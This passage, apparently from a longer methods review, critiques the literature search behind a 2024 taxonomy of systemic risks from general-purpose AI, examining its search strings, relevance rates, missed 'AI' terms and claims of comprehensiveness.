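*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is unusual because it compares two search strings before using one. The team searched Scopus, Web of Science and MyHein, a legal database, for academic work on risks to whole societies or economies. The first string matched records containing words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in the text. The second required a phrase, such as "systemic risk".

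Three reviewers read the titles of up to 200 recent results for each string in each database. They judged 13.4% of the first string's results relevant (64 of 478) and 24.8% of the second's (143 of 576). The team chose the second string because it had produced a higher number and share of relevant papers.

The second string's higher share of relevant papers is a good reason to prefer it if the team has little time for screening. The higher number of relevant papers in its sample adds no further reason. In Scopus and Web of Science, the reviewers read 200 titles for each string, so the more precise string had to produce more of them. The first string should find nearly everything the second finds, and more, because a paper containing the phrase "systemic risk" also contains both words separately. The main exceptions are phrases such as "larger risks", which only the second string accepts.

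The legal database gave the opposite result, with 78 records for the first string and 176 for the second. Unless the exceptions account for the whole difference, the searches there probably did not run as printed.

Both strings require "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose AI", so "AI" alone doesn't match, which seems to be an error. The team drew its search terms partly from eight papers it already knew, including "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks". That title contains none of the required terms for AI, and the second string doesn't match the risk phrase either, because "AI" separates "catastrophic" from "risks". Another of the eight, "Algorithmic Black Swans", has no matching words in its title. The search could still have found both papers through their abstracts or keywords, if the databases held them. The team could have found out by checking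 the search results for the eight papers.

The team included 86 of the 1,781 documents its search found. From these it compiled 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories, such as loss of control, damage to democracy and concentration of power. The categories remain valid despite the faults in the search, for the same reason as McLean and colleagues' list. The search string also specified the scale of a risk but not its type, which left room for unexpected results. One category covers harm to animals and the creation of AI that can suffer, although no search term refers to either.

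The claim that the taxonomy is comprehensive is weaker, for reasons the paper acknowledges. The team chose keywords after a brief, unstructured reading of the literature and may have missed important terms. They also used few databases, made subjective screening decisions and read the included papers quickly for this first version. Any resulting omissions do less damage than the unequal search strings did to Juric and colleagues' comparison of subfields, because the taxonomy lists its categories alphabetically and doesn't rank them by severity or likelihood.
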